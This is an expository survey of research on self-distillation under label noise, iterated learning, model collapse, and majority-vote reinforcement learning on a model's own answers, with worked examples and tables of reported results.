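Jeong and Chung showed the difference by corrupting 85% of the CIFAR-10 training labels in two ways, each leaving 15% of every class correctly labeled. When they spread the errors evenly, each wrong label made up about 9% of the class, and three rounds of students raised test accuracy from 30.7% to 32.3%. When they made one wrong label per class twice as likely as the others, it made up 17%, more than the correct label, and accuracy fell from 24.4% to 21.9%. It fell by a similar amount with a smaller penalty. Accuracy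 did not drop to zero as in the rook example, presumably because real photographs form many overlapping groups instead of one per class.

The same kind of structured noise did no harm at lower levels. With 70% of labels corrupted, the right label still led 30% to 14%, and accuracy rose from 65.0% to 67.9%.

Jeong and Chung also propose a shortcut, in which the student trains on a label that assigns probability one half to each of the teacher's two most probable classes. Under their assumptions, if the right label is the most common in its group, it is always one of those two, and a single round corrects every error. On CIFAR-100 with 85% random noise, the shortcut raised accuracy from 35.3% to 42.2%, while three ordinary rounds raised it to 38.4%. On the CIFAR-10 set where a wrong label was more common than the right one, the shortcut reached 24.9%, compared with 24.4% for the teacher, a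 difference well within the variation between runs.

*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* uses two further types of structured noise. "Hierarchical" noise swaps labels only among similar classes, so that a shark may be labeled a ray or a trout. "Adversarial" noise changes labels to one of the five wrong classes to which a teacher trained on clean labels gives the highest probability. When half the labels are corrupted, the right label keeps 50% of the vote, while each hierarchical alternative gets 12.5% and each adversarial one 10%. Because the right label leads by so much, success under these conditions is little evidence of how self-distillation handles misconceptions that most of a group shares.

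### Where the gain comes from

Das and Sanghavi prove a comparable result for logistic regression, the two-class version of the same classifier. They keep the exponential formula and bound the error of the straight-line approximation to it. They assume that examples from different classes have zero correlation and that a random fraction of the labels are flipped. When few labels are flipped, the teacher already classifies every example correctly. When many are flipped, the teacher and student both reproduce the wrong labels. At intermediate levels, the teacher misclassifies exactly the flipped examples, while the student classifies every example correctly.

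The proof covers only a narrow range of flipped fractions, from 37.5% to 46.1% at one typical setting of the penalty. With 40% of labels flipped, the teacher would score 60% and the student 100%. However, the student is less confident on correctly labelled examples, because its predictions for these move towards the group average too. The gain comes entirely from averaging out the noise, since the two classes have nothing in common in this model and the soft labels therefore cannot pass on resemblances between them.

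Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, asked how much each of these two sources contributes. They trained a linear classifier to separate two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, with some labels flipped. They calculated the error with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but the results agreed well with their simulations. They also chose the best possible settings for every model, so a student could not outperform its teacher merely because the teacher was badly tuned.

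Without label noise, one round of self-distillation improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points. With noise the gains were larger, and students trained on hard pseudo-labels, which discard all information about resemblance, usually gained nearly as much as those trained on soft ones. Medium-sized datasets benefited most, because a teacher trained on little data cannot distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, and one trained on plenty is already so accurate that little improvement is possible. In a check on photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of labels flipped, accuracy rose by about five points on medium-sized datasets and virtually not at all on the largest.

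This seems to conflict with the rook example, where hard labels would be useless. The teacher gives 0.61 to "crow" for the mislabeled rook, so its hard pseudo-label is again "crow", and the student would train on exactly the labels its teacher had. Only the 0.25 for "rook" allows later rounds to correct the mistake. But the teachers of Takanami and colleagues already make predictions that differ from some of their training labels. Whether soft labels matter thus depends on how thoroughly the teacher has memorised its training labels.

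Takanami and colleagues found that repeated rounds can fail in two ways. Under very strong regularization, and with too little data for how scattered the clouds are, endless rounds reduce the classifier to guessing. Stopping once the model has extracted the most signal avoids this. The second failure occurs when one class is rarer than the other. Successive students get better at finding the direction that separates the classes but worse at placing the boundary along it, so they assign too many inputs to one class. Fixing the boundary's offset at the teacher's value largely solved this problem.

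### A small ensemble in one network

Averaging out label noise cannot fully explain why self-distillation helps, since the born-again students improved on CIFAR-100, whose labels are mostly right. Das and Sanghavi trained classifiers on frozen features and saw no gain on clean labels when students learned only from their teachers. The born-again networks learned their features from scratch, which may explain the extra gain.

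Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) develop this idea in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. A network can recognise a car in a picture by its wheels, headlights or windows. Suppose it learns wheels early on. It then classifies most car pictures correctly, and those pictures stop having much effect on training. Too few pictures lack wheels for the network to learn headlights from them, so it memorises them one by one. It classifies every training picture correctly but fails on new pictures of cars whose wheels are hidden. Which feature it learns depends on its random starting weights.

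A student trained from a new random initialization tends to learn a different set of features from its teacher. To match the teacher's soft labels, it must also learn the features the teacher relied on. It ends up with both sets, like a network made by averaging two networks and compressing the result into one.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for a simplified two-layer network and data in which each class has two features and a fraction $\mu$ of the images show only one of them clearly. A single network has an error rate of about $0.5\mu$, a self-distilled one at most $0.26\mu$, and an ensemble of enough independent networks at most $0.01\mu$. The first two figures are roughly what chance would give, since a single network lacks the necessary feature half the time and two independent networks both lack it a quarter of the time.

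Their experiments fit this picture. On CIFAR-100, one type of network scored 71.7% on average and 73.1% after self-distillation. A single network distilled from an ensemble of ten reached 73.7%, and the ensemble itself reached 76.9%. Ensembles brought no improvement on artificial data without multiple features per class. Self-distillation also generally failed to help models that can only reweight a fixed set of features, as expected if the gain comes from learning new features.

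By this account, self-distillation can remove errors specific to one training run, but not those that every run makes. If all the car pictures in a training set had a dealer's watermark in the corner, nearly every network would learn to recognize cars by the watermark, and no student would learn the wheel features its teacher missed. The account also requires the student to start from new random weights, because a student that continues from its teacher's weights, or starts from the same initial weights as its teacher did, does not learn an independent set of features.

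If each student adds features of its own, later students should keep improving. Pham and colleagues tested this with three rounds of self-distillation on CIFAR-10 in twelve settings, and the third student beat the first in only three. In a typical case, the teacher's accuracy was 95.57%, and the three students reached 95.84%, 95.60% and 95.59% in turn. Accuracy rose every round in two settings. In one setting, the first student scored 0.01 points below its teacher.

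These results are evidence against the idea that the ensemble keeps growing, but weaker evidence against the original theorem, which covers a single round. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and a network that is already 95% accurate may have few useful features left to find. Pham and colleagues prefer another explanation, that students settle in flatter minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Training that seeks flat minima directly, without a teacher, beat the best self-distilled student in three of their four combinations of network and data preparation and about tied in the fourth. Even if flatness explains the gain, it does not let us predict which mistakes a student will stop making.

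### Students that exaggerate

Students can be more confident than their teachers, although both averaging and ensembles suggest they would be more moderate. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities that teachers and students gave to the teacher's preferred class on each example. Where an image classifier was unsure, its student was typically even less sure. In most of the language tasks, where the teacher was confident, the student was often more confident. This happened even when both had the same architecture, so the student could in principle have matched its teacher exactly.

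Nagarajan and colleagues offer an explanation close to the regression theory, but it replaces the explicit penalty with the gradual way networks learn. In linear regression trained by gradient descent, a direction with eigenvalue $d$ reaches a share $1-e^{-d\tau}$ of its target after training time $\tau$, so the model fits strong directions, those with large $d$, faster. The student's target is the teacher's unfinished fit, so the student's share of the original target is the product of two such factors. Take directions with $d=1$ and $d=0.2$, and train teacher and student for $\tau=3$ each. The student reaches 90% of the original target in the strong direction but only 20% in the weak one. An ordinary model stopped at the same 90% in the strong direction would reach 37% in the weak one. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the student always lags behind such a model in the weaker direction,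 and they observed the same tendency in small neural networks.

The lag is useful when labels are noisy. When a fifth of the CIFAR-100 labels were flipped at random, the student gave the wrong labels even less probability than the teacher had, and accuracy rose from 69.8% to 72.7%. But a correct label on an unusual photograph is also slow to learn, so the student fits it less well too, much as repeated smoothing erased the real cold snap.

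Self-distillation lowered accuracy in four of the six text classification settings where Nagarajan and colleagues tried it, by up to a percentage point. They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which they adapted to each task. Accuracy stayed level in one setting and rose in one, on film reviews, the only task where the teacher had fitted every training label. They suspect that the two are connected, because a teacher that has not yet fitted its labels has not fully learned some important direction, and the student learns it even less well.

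A controlled experiment supports this. One teacher was trained to fit all of CIFAR-100 and another to fit only half of it, and each was then distilled on the whole set. The first teacher's student did better than its teacher, and the second's did worse. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the teacher got only 78% of the training images right, and a student trained with its outputs throughout only matched the teacher's test accuracy of 69.35%. A student that switched to the true labels partway through reached 69.75%. One exception was a teacher with 89% training accuracy on a smaller version of ImageNet, whose student still did slightly better than it did.

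### Confirmation bias

Mistakes become harder to remove when the examples have no true labels. In semi-supervised learning, a developer has a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones, and the model supplies pseudo-labels for the unlabeled images as it trains. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that a model trained naively this way overfits to its own wrong pseudo-labels, a problem known as confirmation bias. A wrong early guess becomes a training target, training makes the model more confident in the guess, and the next pseudo-label repeats it.

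This differs from the averaging that Jeong and Chung describe in two ways. Their students start from scratch each round, whereas here the model continues from weights that already contain the mistake. Their chain also begins with given labels on every example, so a wrong output for one example is averaged with mostly right labels on its neighbours. In semi-supervised learning, the neighbours' labels may come from the same mistaken model.

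Arazo and colleagues reduced the bias by training on blends of two images, with the labels blended to match, and by guaranteeing a minimum number of truly labeled images in each small batch. Blending is a form of regularization that makes any single pseudo-label harder to memorise, while the true labels are an outside check that keeps correcting the model throughout training. With both, pseudo-labeling matched or beat the best rival methods of the time on several image collections.

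*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias, measured by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, gets worse as the number of true labels falls. Adding pseudo-labels from another source, such as clustering similar images, helped more when done early. The model's own labels contain the most mistakes at the start of training, and adding other labels at that point means the model trains less on its own.

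## What many rounds converge to

The regression and classification results above concern one set of labels passed through a series of students. If each model instead generates new data for the next, it is less clear how much of the first data set survives. Cognitive scientists had worked out an answer by 2007, while studying how a language changes as each generation learns it from the previous one.

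### Iterated learning

In iterated learning, the first learner receives some data, chooses a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses it to generate data for the second learner. The second learner does the same for the third, and so on. Each later learner sees only the data generated by the learner just before it.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed learners that follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner gives each hypothesis $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$ before it sees any data. The prior expresses its inductive bias, since a hypothesis with a low prior needs more evidence before the learner adopts it. After seeing data $d$, the learner holds the posterior probability

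$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)},\qquad P(d)=\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h').$$

The learner then draws one hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and teaches from it. All learners share the same prior and know how each hypothesis generates data.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of a learner holding $h$ approaches $P(h)$ as the chain grows, whatever data started it. The main step is to show that the prior reproduces itself. If a teacher's hypothesis is distributed according to the prior, its data have the distribution $P(d)$, and the probability that the next learner draws $h$ is

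$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h).$$

A standard result about random processes shows that if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, only one such self-reproducing distribution exists, and the chain approaches it from any starting point. Intuitively, the original data influence the chain once, while the prior influences it in every round.

The theorem requires that different hypotheses can sometimes produce the same data. If each hypothesis produced data that no other could, every learner would recover its teacher's hypothesis exactly, and the chain would stay at the hypothesis it started with.

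People behave in roughly this way. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, describe an experiment in which the first participant saw a cloud of points scattered around a falling line and had to reproduce it from memory. Each later participant did the same with the previous participant's reproduction. After nine rounds the points lay around a rising line, and starting from random points led to the same result.

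### A chain with two hypotheses

A small example shows how fast this can happen. Hypothesis A has a prior of 0.8 and hypothesis B has a prior of 0.2. Each teacher sends one signal, and 90% of the time it matches the hypothesis the teacher holds ($a$ for A, $b$ for B).

A learner that receives $b$ compares $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ for B with $0.1\times0.8=0.08$ for A, so its posterior for B is $0.18/0.26$, or about 0.69. After $a$, the posterior for B is only 0.03. If the teacher holds B, the learner therefore ends up with B with probability $0.9\times0.69+0.1\times0.03\approx0.63$. If the teacher holds A, the probability is about 0.09. Writing $p_t$ for the probability of B after $t$ rounds, we get

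$$p_{t+1}\approx0.094+0.532\,p_t,$$

which has its fixed point at 0.2. Each round removes a little under half of the remaining distance to the prior. The table starts the chain from a teacher that holds B, and also shows a second type of learner, which always picks the likeliest hypothesis instead of sampling one.

| Round | Samples, prior of B 0.2 | Picks likeliest, prior of B 0.2 | Picks likeliest, prior of B 0.05 |
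|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |

The limit of 0.2 means that, after many rounds, about a fifth of chains hold B at any given time. Each individual chain keeps switching between A and B forever.

The learner that picks the likeliest hypothesis behaves differently. With a prior of 0.2 on B, it follows the signal, choosing B after $b$ and A after $a$. The signal is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, so the chain settles at one half. The result is the same for any prior between 0.1 and 0.9. With a prior of 0.05, A remains likelier even after $b$, by 0.095 to 0.045. The learner then picks A whichever signal it receives, and B never returns. A sampling learner with the same prior would still hold B 5% of the time.

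A learner of this second type can also exaggerate its bias without eliminating the alternative. Griffiths and Kalish give a formula for the case where some signals fit both hypotheses equally well. If half the signals are like this and the rest work as before, B settles at about 8%, less than half its prior of 20%, because the learner chooses A whenever the signal is uninformative. They found that such chains generally tend towards hypotheses with a high prior, but the outcome also depends on how noisy the data are and how much the hypotheses overlap.

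Using more data per round slows the drift. With three signals per round, the sampling chain still holds B with probability 0.59 after five rounds. With ten, the chain takes about 290 rounds to move halfway to the prior. Chazelle and Wang proved that a chain can keep its original hypothesis forever, with probability as close to one as desired, if each round uses slightly more data than the last. The chance of losing the hypothesis in a round falls exponentially with the number of examples, so for a finite set of hypotheses, the examples per round only need to grow logarithmically with the number of rounds. For the continuous problems they studied, a simple chain needs the examples per round to grow nearly in proportion to the number of rounds.

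### Which misconceptions survive

The theorem applies equally to true and false claims. Suppose a museum's records teach a model that the museum closes on Tuesdays, which is true, and that it has a café, which is false. If the model's prior favours neither claim, a long chain loses both, and its answers return to what the learner would have guessed without the records. The chain removes misconceptions learned from the first data, along with everything true learned from it, but ends up with any misconception rooted in the inductive bias, even if the first data contradicted it.

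The prior depends on the weights each round starts from. If every student starts with random weights, the prior comes from the network's design and training method. Starting every student from the same pretrained language model adds whatever that model learned from its original training text, including popular misconceptions, so the chain returns to those too. Restarting from the same weights therefore protects only against errors introduced after those weights were fixed.

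The theorem does not apply to continued training, because the learners no longer share a prior and traces of the first data can persist in the weights.

### Language models as iterated learners

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this framework to language models that learn from each other's output in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. Their theory covers learners that pick the most likely hypothesis and receive enough examples in each round. They argue that after enough rounds, all the probability ends up on a single hypothesis, a local peak of the prior. This is a stronger claim than convergence to the prior, under which less favoured hypotheses keep their prior probability.

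They also add a step between learning and teaching, in which the learner applies what it has learned to a task and drops hypotheses that fail. The chain then ends on a peak among the remaining hypotheses. Filtering the outputs can have the same effect, so a developer who knows about a bad bias can in principle exclude it.

The peak the chain reaches may still depend on where it starts. In the two-hypothesis example, suppose the learner starts with B and in each round receives ten signals in the proportions B predicts, nine $b$ and one $a$. It picks B every time, and the chain never reaches A despite A's higher prior. Ren and colleagues note that too many examples per round slow the process, because the data then outweigh the prior.

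In their first experiments, the models' weights stayed fixed, and each model learned only from examples in its prompt. The models had to work out which of five objects switch on a light. Each object could be "on", "off" or "undetermined", which gives 243 possible rules. Over the rounds, the model's probability became concentrated on very few of these rules. The researchers then introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding an instruction, irrelevant to the rule, to turn off the screen after the experiment. When the examples were weak evidence, the model's belief that the screen was "off" rose almost to certainty at five of the six strengths of bias they tried.

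The rules also became less accurate on the original evidence. By the last round of plain imitation, the rules from one version of GPT-3.5 explained on average only 4.8 of the eight examples that had started the chain. The average was 7.7 when a program checked each rule against those examples and reported the failures to the model, and 7.0 when the model checked its own rule.

In a second task, models invented acronyms, and the researchers tracked how many were common words. Chains that started with four to ten common words among twenty examples ended with at least 92% common words. Those that started with two ended with 44% on average. The bias towards common words grew in every case, but after this number of rounds the result still depended on the initial examples.

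Ren and colleagues updated a model's weights in only one experiment. They trained Llama 2 over several rounds to prefer those of its own answers that another model had judged most helpful, and the answers grew longer each round. They interpret this as the strengthening of an existing bias towards length, but model judges are known to favour long answers, so the judge may have caused much of the growth. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers reduced the growth.

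### Ten generations of text

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the idea by training two language models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on ordinary text. Each model had about seven billion parameters. The first training set consisted of 50,000 passages of existing text. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on them. The theorem requires this fresh start.

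The experiment compared three filters. One kept every passage, another kept a random 70%, and the third kept the 70% that scored best on three tests of whether a passage communicates its content. For these tests, a larger language model answered questions about the passage, checked it for contradictions and summarised it.

The main measure was how systematically sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Without a filter, Llama 2's score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, above the 0.43 of human-written text, and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Its score on a separate test of interpreting new combinations of familiar words likewise rose from 34% to 39% and then fell to 21%. Random filtering made no detectable difference to either measure. With the quality filter, the main score was still 0.48 after ten generations, and 0.47 when a model from another family did the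 scoring.

The score could have risen at first because the early rounds cleaned up messy human text. To test this, the researchers started another chain from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Its score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. The two unfiltered chains ended with similar scores despite starting from different text, which is consistent with the first data losing their influence. But both scores were still changing after ten generations, so the figures do not show where they would settle.

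Ren and colleagues describe a steady strengthening of bias, which does not predict a rise and then a fall, but one of their simulations suggests how that could happen. Idealised Bayesian learners name four objects with four possible words, which allows 256 languages. The prior favours languages with short descriptions. A language that uses one word for everything has the shortest description and a prior probability of about 0.6. A systematic language, with one part of each word for colour and another for shape, has a longer description but is still simpler than four arbitrary names. Chains of pure imitation ended with one word for everything. When the learners also had to communicate successfully, the chains ended with the systematic language. In the larger experiment, the same preference for simplicity could first have favoured systematic structure over irregularity and then favoured something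 simpler but less expressive.

Other changes went in only one direction. The share of regular verb forms in English rose from 62% to 87%. Mistakes such as "wringed" for "wrung" appeared by the third generation, while the very common "went" mostly survived. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. The quality filter slowed the loss of irregular verbs, but the regular share still reached 71%. Its three tests did little to favor "wrung", since a reader understands "wringed" just as well.

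The speed of these changes also fits the theory, in which the two-hypothesis chain moves faster with fewer signals. When the researchers cut the passages per generation to 5,000, the peak came in the first or second generation instead of the third.

### Are neural networks Bayesian learners?

The theorem assumes that learners sample from a posterior, which ordinary training by gradient descent does not explicitly do. Griffiths and Kalish point out that gradient descent can count as picking the most likely hypothesis. If so, the relevant results are the less tidy ones, in which the outcome also depends on the noise and the amount of data.

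Small networks do pass on their biases. In *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning*, Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) studied words such as "at least three", which stay true when the number of things goes up, unlike "an even number of". Networks learn the first type more easily. According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), these words became dominant over 300 generations of ten small networks, even though the chains started from random meanings. This supports the broad prediction but doesn't show that the networks sampled from anything like a posterior.

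For language models, the most direct tests again keep the weights fixed. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 chains of twelve rounds each, and the answers settled into distributions much like those from human participants. In a similar task about causes and effects, the recovered prior predicted GPT-4's other judgements slightly better than a uniform prior did on three of four measures. Even so, Zhu and Griffiths describe neural networks as far from ideal Bayesian learners.

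In one of their experiments, GPT-4 predicted coin tosses from earlier tosses, and the chains drifted towards coins that always land heads or always land tails. People produce the same pattern, but few people believe that most coins are like this. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation. Suppose the model has no relevant prior and predicts the proportion it has just seen. If it sees three heads in ten tosses, it predicts 30%, and the next ten tosses come from a coin with that bias. By chance, those tosses may contain two heads or five, so the next prediction would be 20% or 50%. Once a batch contains no heads, or only heads, the prediction can't change again. The expected proportion stays the same from round to round, so a chain that starts with three heads in ten ends at "always heads" with probability 30% and at "always tails" with probability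 70%. If a researcher takes this endpoint for the model's belief, the result is what Cui and Yu call a "false prior".

They propose varying the starting data to distinguish a Bayesian sampler from a copier. A Bayesian sampler should reach the same distribution each time, whereas a copier's final distribution depends on the starting data. In the coin task, GPT-4o mini behaved like the copier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 reached the same distribution from every start, and it was not concentrated at both extremes. In the lifespan task, all six models tested were insensitive to the starting data. The Bayesian description can therefore fit a model on one task and fail on another.

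None of this settles what happens when training changes the model's weights, as self-distillation does. Guo and colleagues call their use of the theory a structural correspondence and say that the conditions under which fine-tuning approximates sampling from a posterior remain an open question. The theorem is better evidence for the direction of drift than for its endpoint. A large network's prior is also hard to determine without running such chains.

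### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that generative models trained on their predecessors' output lose the rare parts of the original data and eventually produce a narrow range of outputs. This decline is called model collapse.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists three sources of error that accumulate over the rounds. A finite sample misses rare items, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best fit even when the model could represent it. The first alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose one passage in 50,000 contains a certain phrase, and a model learns that frequency exactly. If the model generates 50,000 new passages, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. A successor that only copies the frequencies in those passages will then never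 use it. Sampling that avoids unlikely tokens removes rare items faster.

Xie and Hu report that in the simplest model of a language model trained only on its own output, all probability ends up on a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of being that one equals its original probability. This extends the coin chain to more than two outcomes. A model that starts out answering a question wrongly 30% of the time will therefore end up always wrong in 30% of chains and always right in the other 70%. Average accuracy over many such questions does not change, but the model loses its uncertainty about all of them.

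The Bayesian chain ends differently from a chain of copiers because a hypothesis that disappears for a few rounds can come back if its prior is above zero, whereas a copier's losses are permanent. Real models are presumably somewhere in between, and both chance and bias affect what they lose. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) emphasizes bias and describes collapse as text slowly adapting to the preferences of models rather than people.

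### Keeping the real data

Collapse in this form depends on each generation's data replacing the previous generation's. In a 2024 paper, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that it does not happen if developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it.

A simple calculation shows why this works. Suppose each model estimates an average from a batch of measurements, then generates an equally large batch, with the same spread, for the next model. Let $v$ be the expected squared error of the first estimate, which uses real measurements. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds a new sampling error on top of the old ones, and after 100 rounds the expected squared error is $100v$. If the batches accumulate, the new batch in round $t$ makes up only a fraction $1/t$ of the pool and moves the estimate by only that fraction of its sampling error. The total is then

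$$v\left(1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\cdots\right)<1.65\,v,$$

however long the chain. By round 100 the real measurements are only 1% of the pool, yet they still hold the estimate in place, because the later batches scatter around estimates that the real data had already fixed.

Real data act as an outside check here, but only on the information they contain. If the thermometer used for the original measurements reads two degrees too high, the accumulated pool keeps that error. The original labels had the same effect in regression.

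Xie and Hu also cite work that seems to contradict these encouraging results, finding that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that larger models can be more vulnerable. The conflict is partly over what "collapse" means. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, that researchers use the term in several senses. According to Guo and colleagues, the paper identifies eight. In the calculation above, accumulation prevents collapse if the term means error that grows without limit, but not if it means any loss compared with training on real data alone, because the error still rises by up to 65%.

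Whether a model has collapsed can depend on the definition of collapse. In Guo and colleagues' unfiltered Llama 2 chain, the text was more systematic by the third generation than at the start, which hardly counts as decline. But irregular verb forms had already fallen by 11%, which would count as collapse under a definition based on the loss of rare items.

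## Language models trained on their own answers: errors that cancel and errors that add up

A language model can train selectively on its own answers instead of imitating everything its predecessor wrote. It attempts the same problem many times, and training reinforces its most common answer. On mathematics problems, this majority-vote training often works nearly as well as training with the correct answers.

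A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and treats the most common one as correct. Reinforcement learning then makes the attempts that reached it more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, the method behind most of the experiments below, each attempt is weighted by its score minus the average score for its problem. If 10 of 16 attempts match the most common answer and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.625. Training then makes each of the 10 more likely with a weight of 0.375 and each of the other six less likely with a weight of 0.625. If all 16 agree, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect. The updated model generates the attempts for the next batch of problems, so the procedure amounts to many very short rounds of continued training, with the most common answer as the pseudo-label.

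### Sharpening

Taken one problem at a time, a vote cannot tell the model anything new. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what it does instead. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, a full update changes it to $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\lambda}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. (In practice, each update goes only part of the way.) If the factor $e^{1/\lambda}$ is 2, an answer that starts at 40% reaches 57% after one full update and 96% after five. All other answers shrink in proportion, including the right one if the vote went against it.

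He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if every update makes that answer more likely and the vote never switches to another. They call this sharpening because the model only becomes more certain of the answer it already preferred. They also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confident answers. In 22 cases, training did not change whether the model's preferred answer was correct.

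Sharpening can still raise a model's accuracy, because a model that gets a problem right 60% of the time ends up always getting it right. But it leaves the majority answer to each problem unchanged, so it cannot raise the accuracy of a majority vote. That accuracy nevertheless rose when Yuxin Zuo and colleagues used TTRL, an early version of majority-vote training, to train a seven-billion-parameter model on the problems of MATH-500, a standard test, without their answers. According to Wilson and colleagues, the accuracy of a vote among 64 attempts went from 66.4% to 85.2%.

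He and colleagues saw a similar effect when they chose 32 training problems on which the initial vote was almost always wrong. Training made the model certain of its wrong answers to these problems, yet its accuracy on other competition problems improved. Training on some problems must therefore affect the model's answers to others, which the theorem doesn't account for.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

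Wilson and colleagues look for the explanation in the weights, which all problems share. Each update sums the gradients from a whole batch. With 64 to 128 problems in the batch, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore barely affects the output on its own problem, and wrong labels matter only if the errors from many of them add up.

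They compare the update from voted labels with the gold update, which the same attempts would have produced with the true labels:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The shrinkage $\beta$ is the part of the gold update missing from the update that the voted labels produce, and it acts like a lower learning rate. The error $E_\perp$ is at right angles to the gold update, so it moves the model in a different direction. The misdirection $R_\perp$ is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of the gold update.

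Random labeling errors shrink the training update but, on average, don't change its direction as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If each attempt's correctness label flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the update from correct labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, it is 40% as large. At 50% it is zero, and above 50% it points in the opposite direction.

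Votes are wrong about whole problems, not single attempts. For a batch of $B$ problems, of which a share $\varepsilon$ have a wrong vote, Wilson and colleagues derive

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

Here $s_e$ is the typical size of the sideways error from one wrongly labelled problem, and $s_g$ is the typical size of one problem's gold push. The coherence $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors from different problems point in the same direction. It is 0 if their directions are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. $\rho_g$ is the same measure for the gold pushes.

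If 30% of the votes are wrong in a batch of 256 problems, there are about 77 errors. Their sum is only about nine times as long as a single error if their directions are unrelated, because most of them cancel, but 77 times as long if they all point the same way. The updates from gold labels always have some direction in common, so their sum grows faster with batch size than the sum of unrelated errors, but not faster than the sum of errors that share a direction.

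The table works this out for 30% wrong votes, equal sizes ($s_e=s_g$) and a gold coherence of 0.02.

| Problems per batch | Misdirection, incoherent errors ($\rho_e=0$) | Misdirection, coherent errors ($\rho_e=0.045$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Without shrinkage, a misdirection of 0.04 turns the update by about 2 degrees, and one of 0.45 turns it by about 24 degrees. When errors are coherent, increasing the batch size lowers the misdirection only toward a floor of $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$. Reducing the wrong votes from 30% to 10% would lower this floor from 0.45 to 0.15.

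Incoherent errors drop out of the formula in a large enough batch, however common they are. The update can still be bad, because the formula measures error relative to the full gold update. If shrinkage has removed most of that update, a small push in the wrong direction can be larger than what remains.

### Measuring the errors of real votes

To find out whether the errors in real votes are coherent, Wilson and colleagues recorded each attempt's gradient, which is the direction the weights would have to move to make that attempt more likely. From these gradients they could calculate the update that any set of labels would produce from the same attempts.

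Two gold updates from different problems already differ a good deal, so a perfect match is too strict a standard. The researchers therefore split the problems into halves and measured the cosine of the angle between a voted update from one half and a gold update from the other. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The last column of the table gives the estimated cosine for an unlimited number of problems, with a 95% interval. Estimates can exceed the true maximum of 1 by chance.

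| Model | Gold and gold | Vote and gold | Estimate without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

A voted update is thus about as close in direction to a gold update as a second gold update is. The evidence is weaker for the Llama models, because their intervals are wide enough that the two directions could differ by about 20 degrees.

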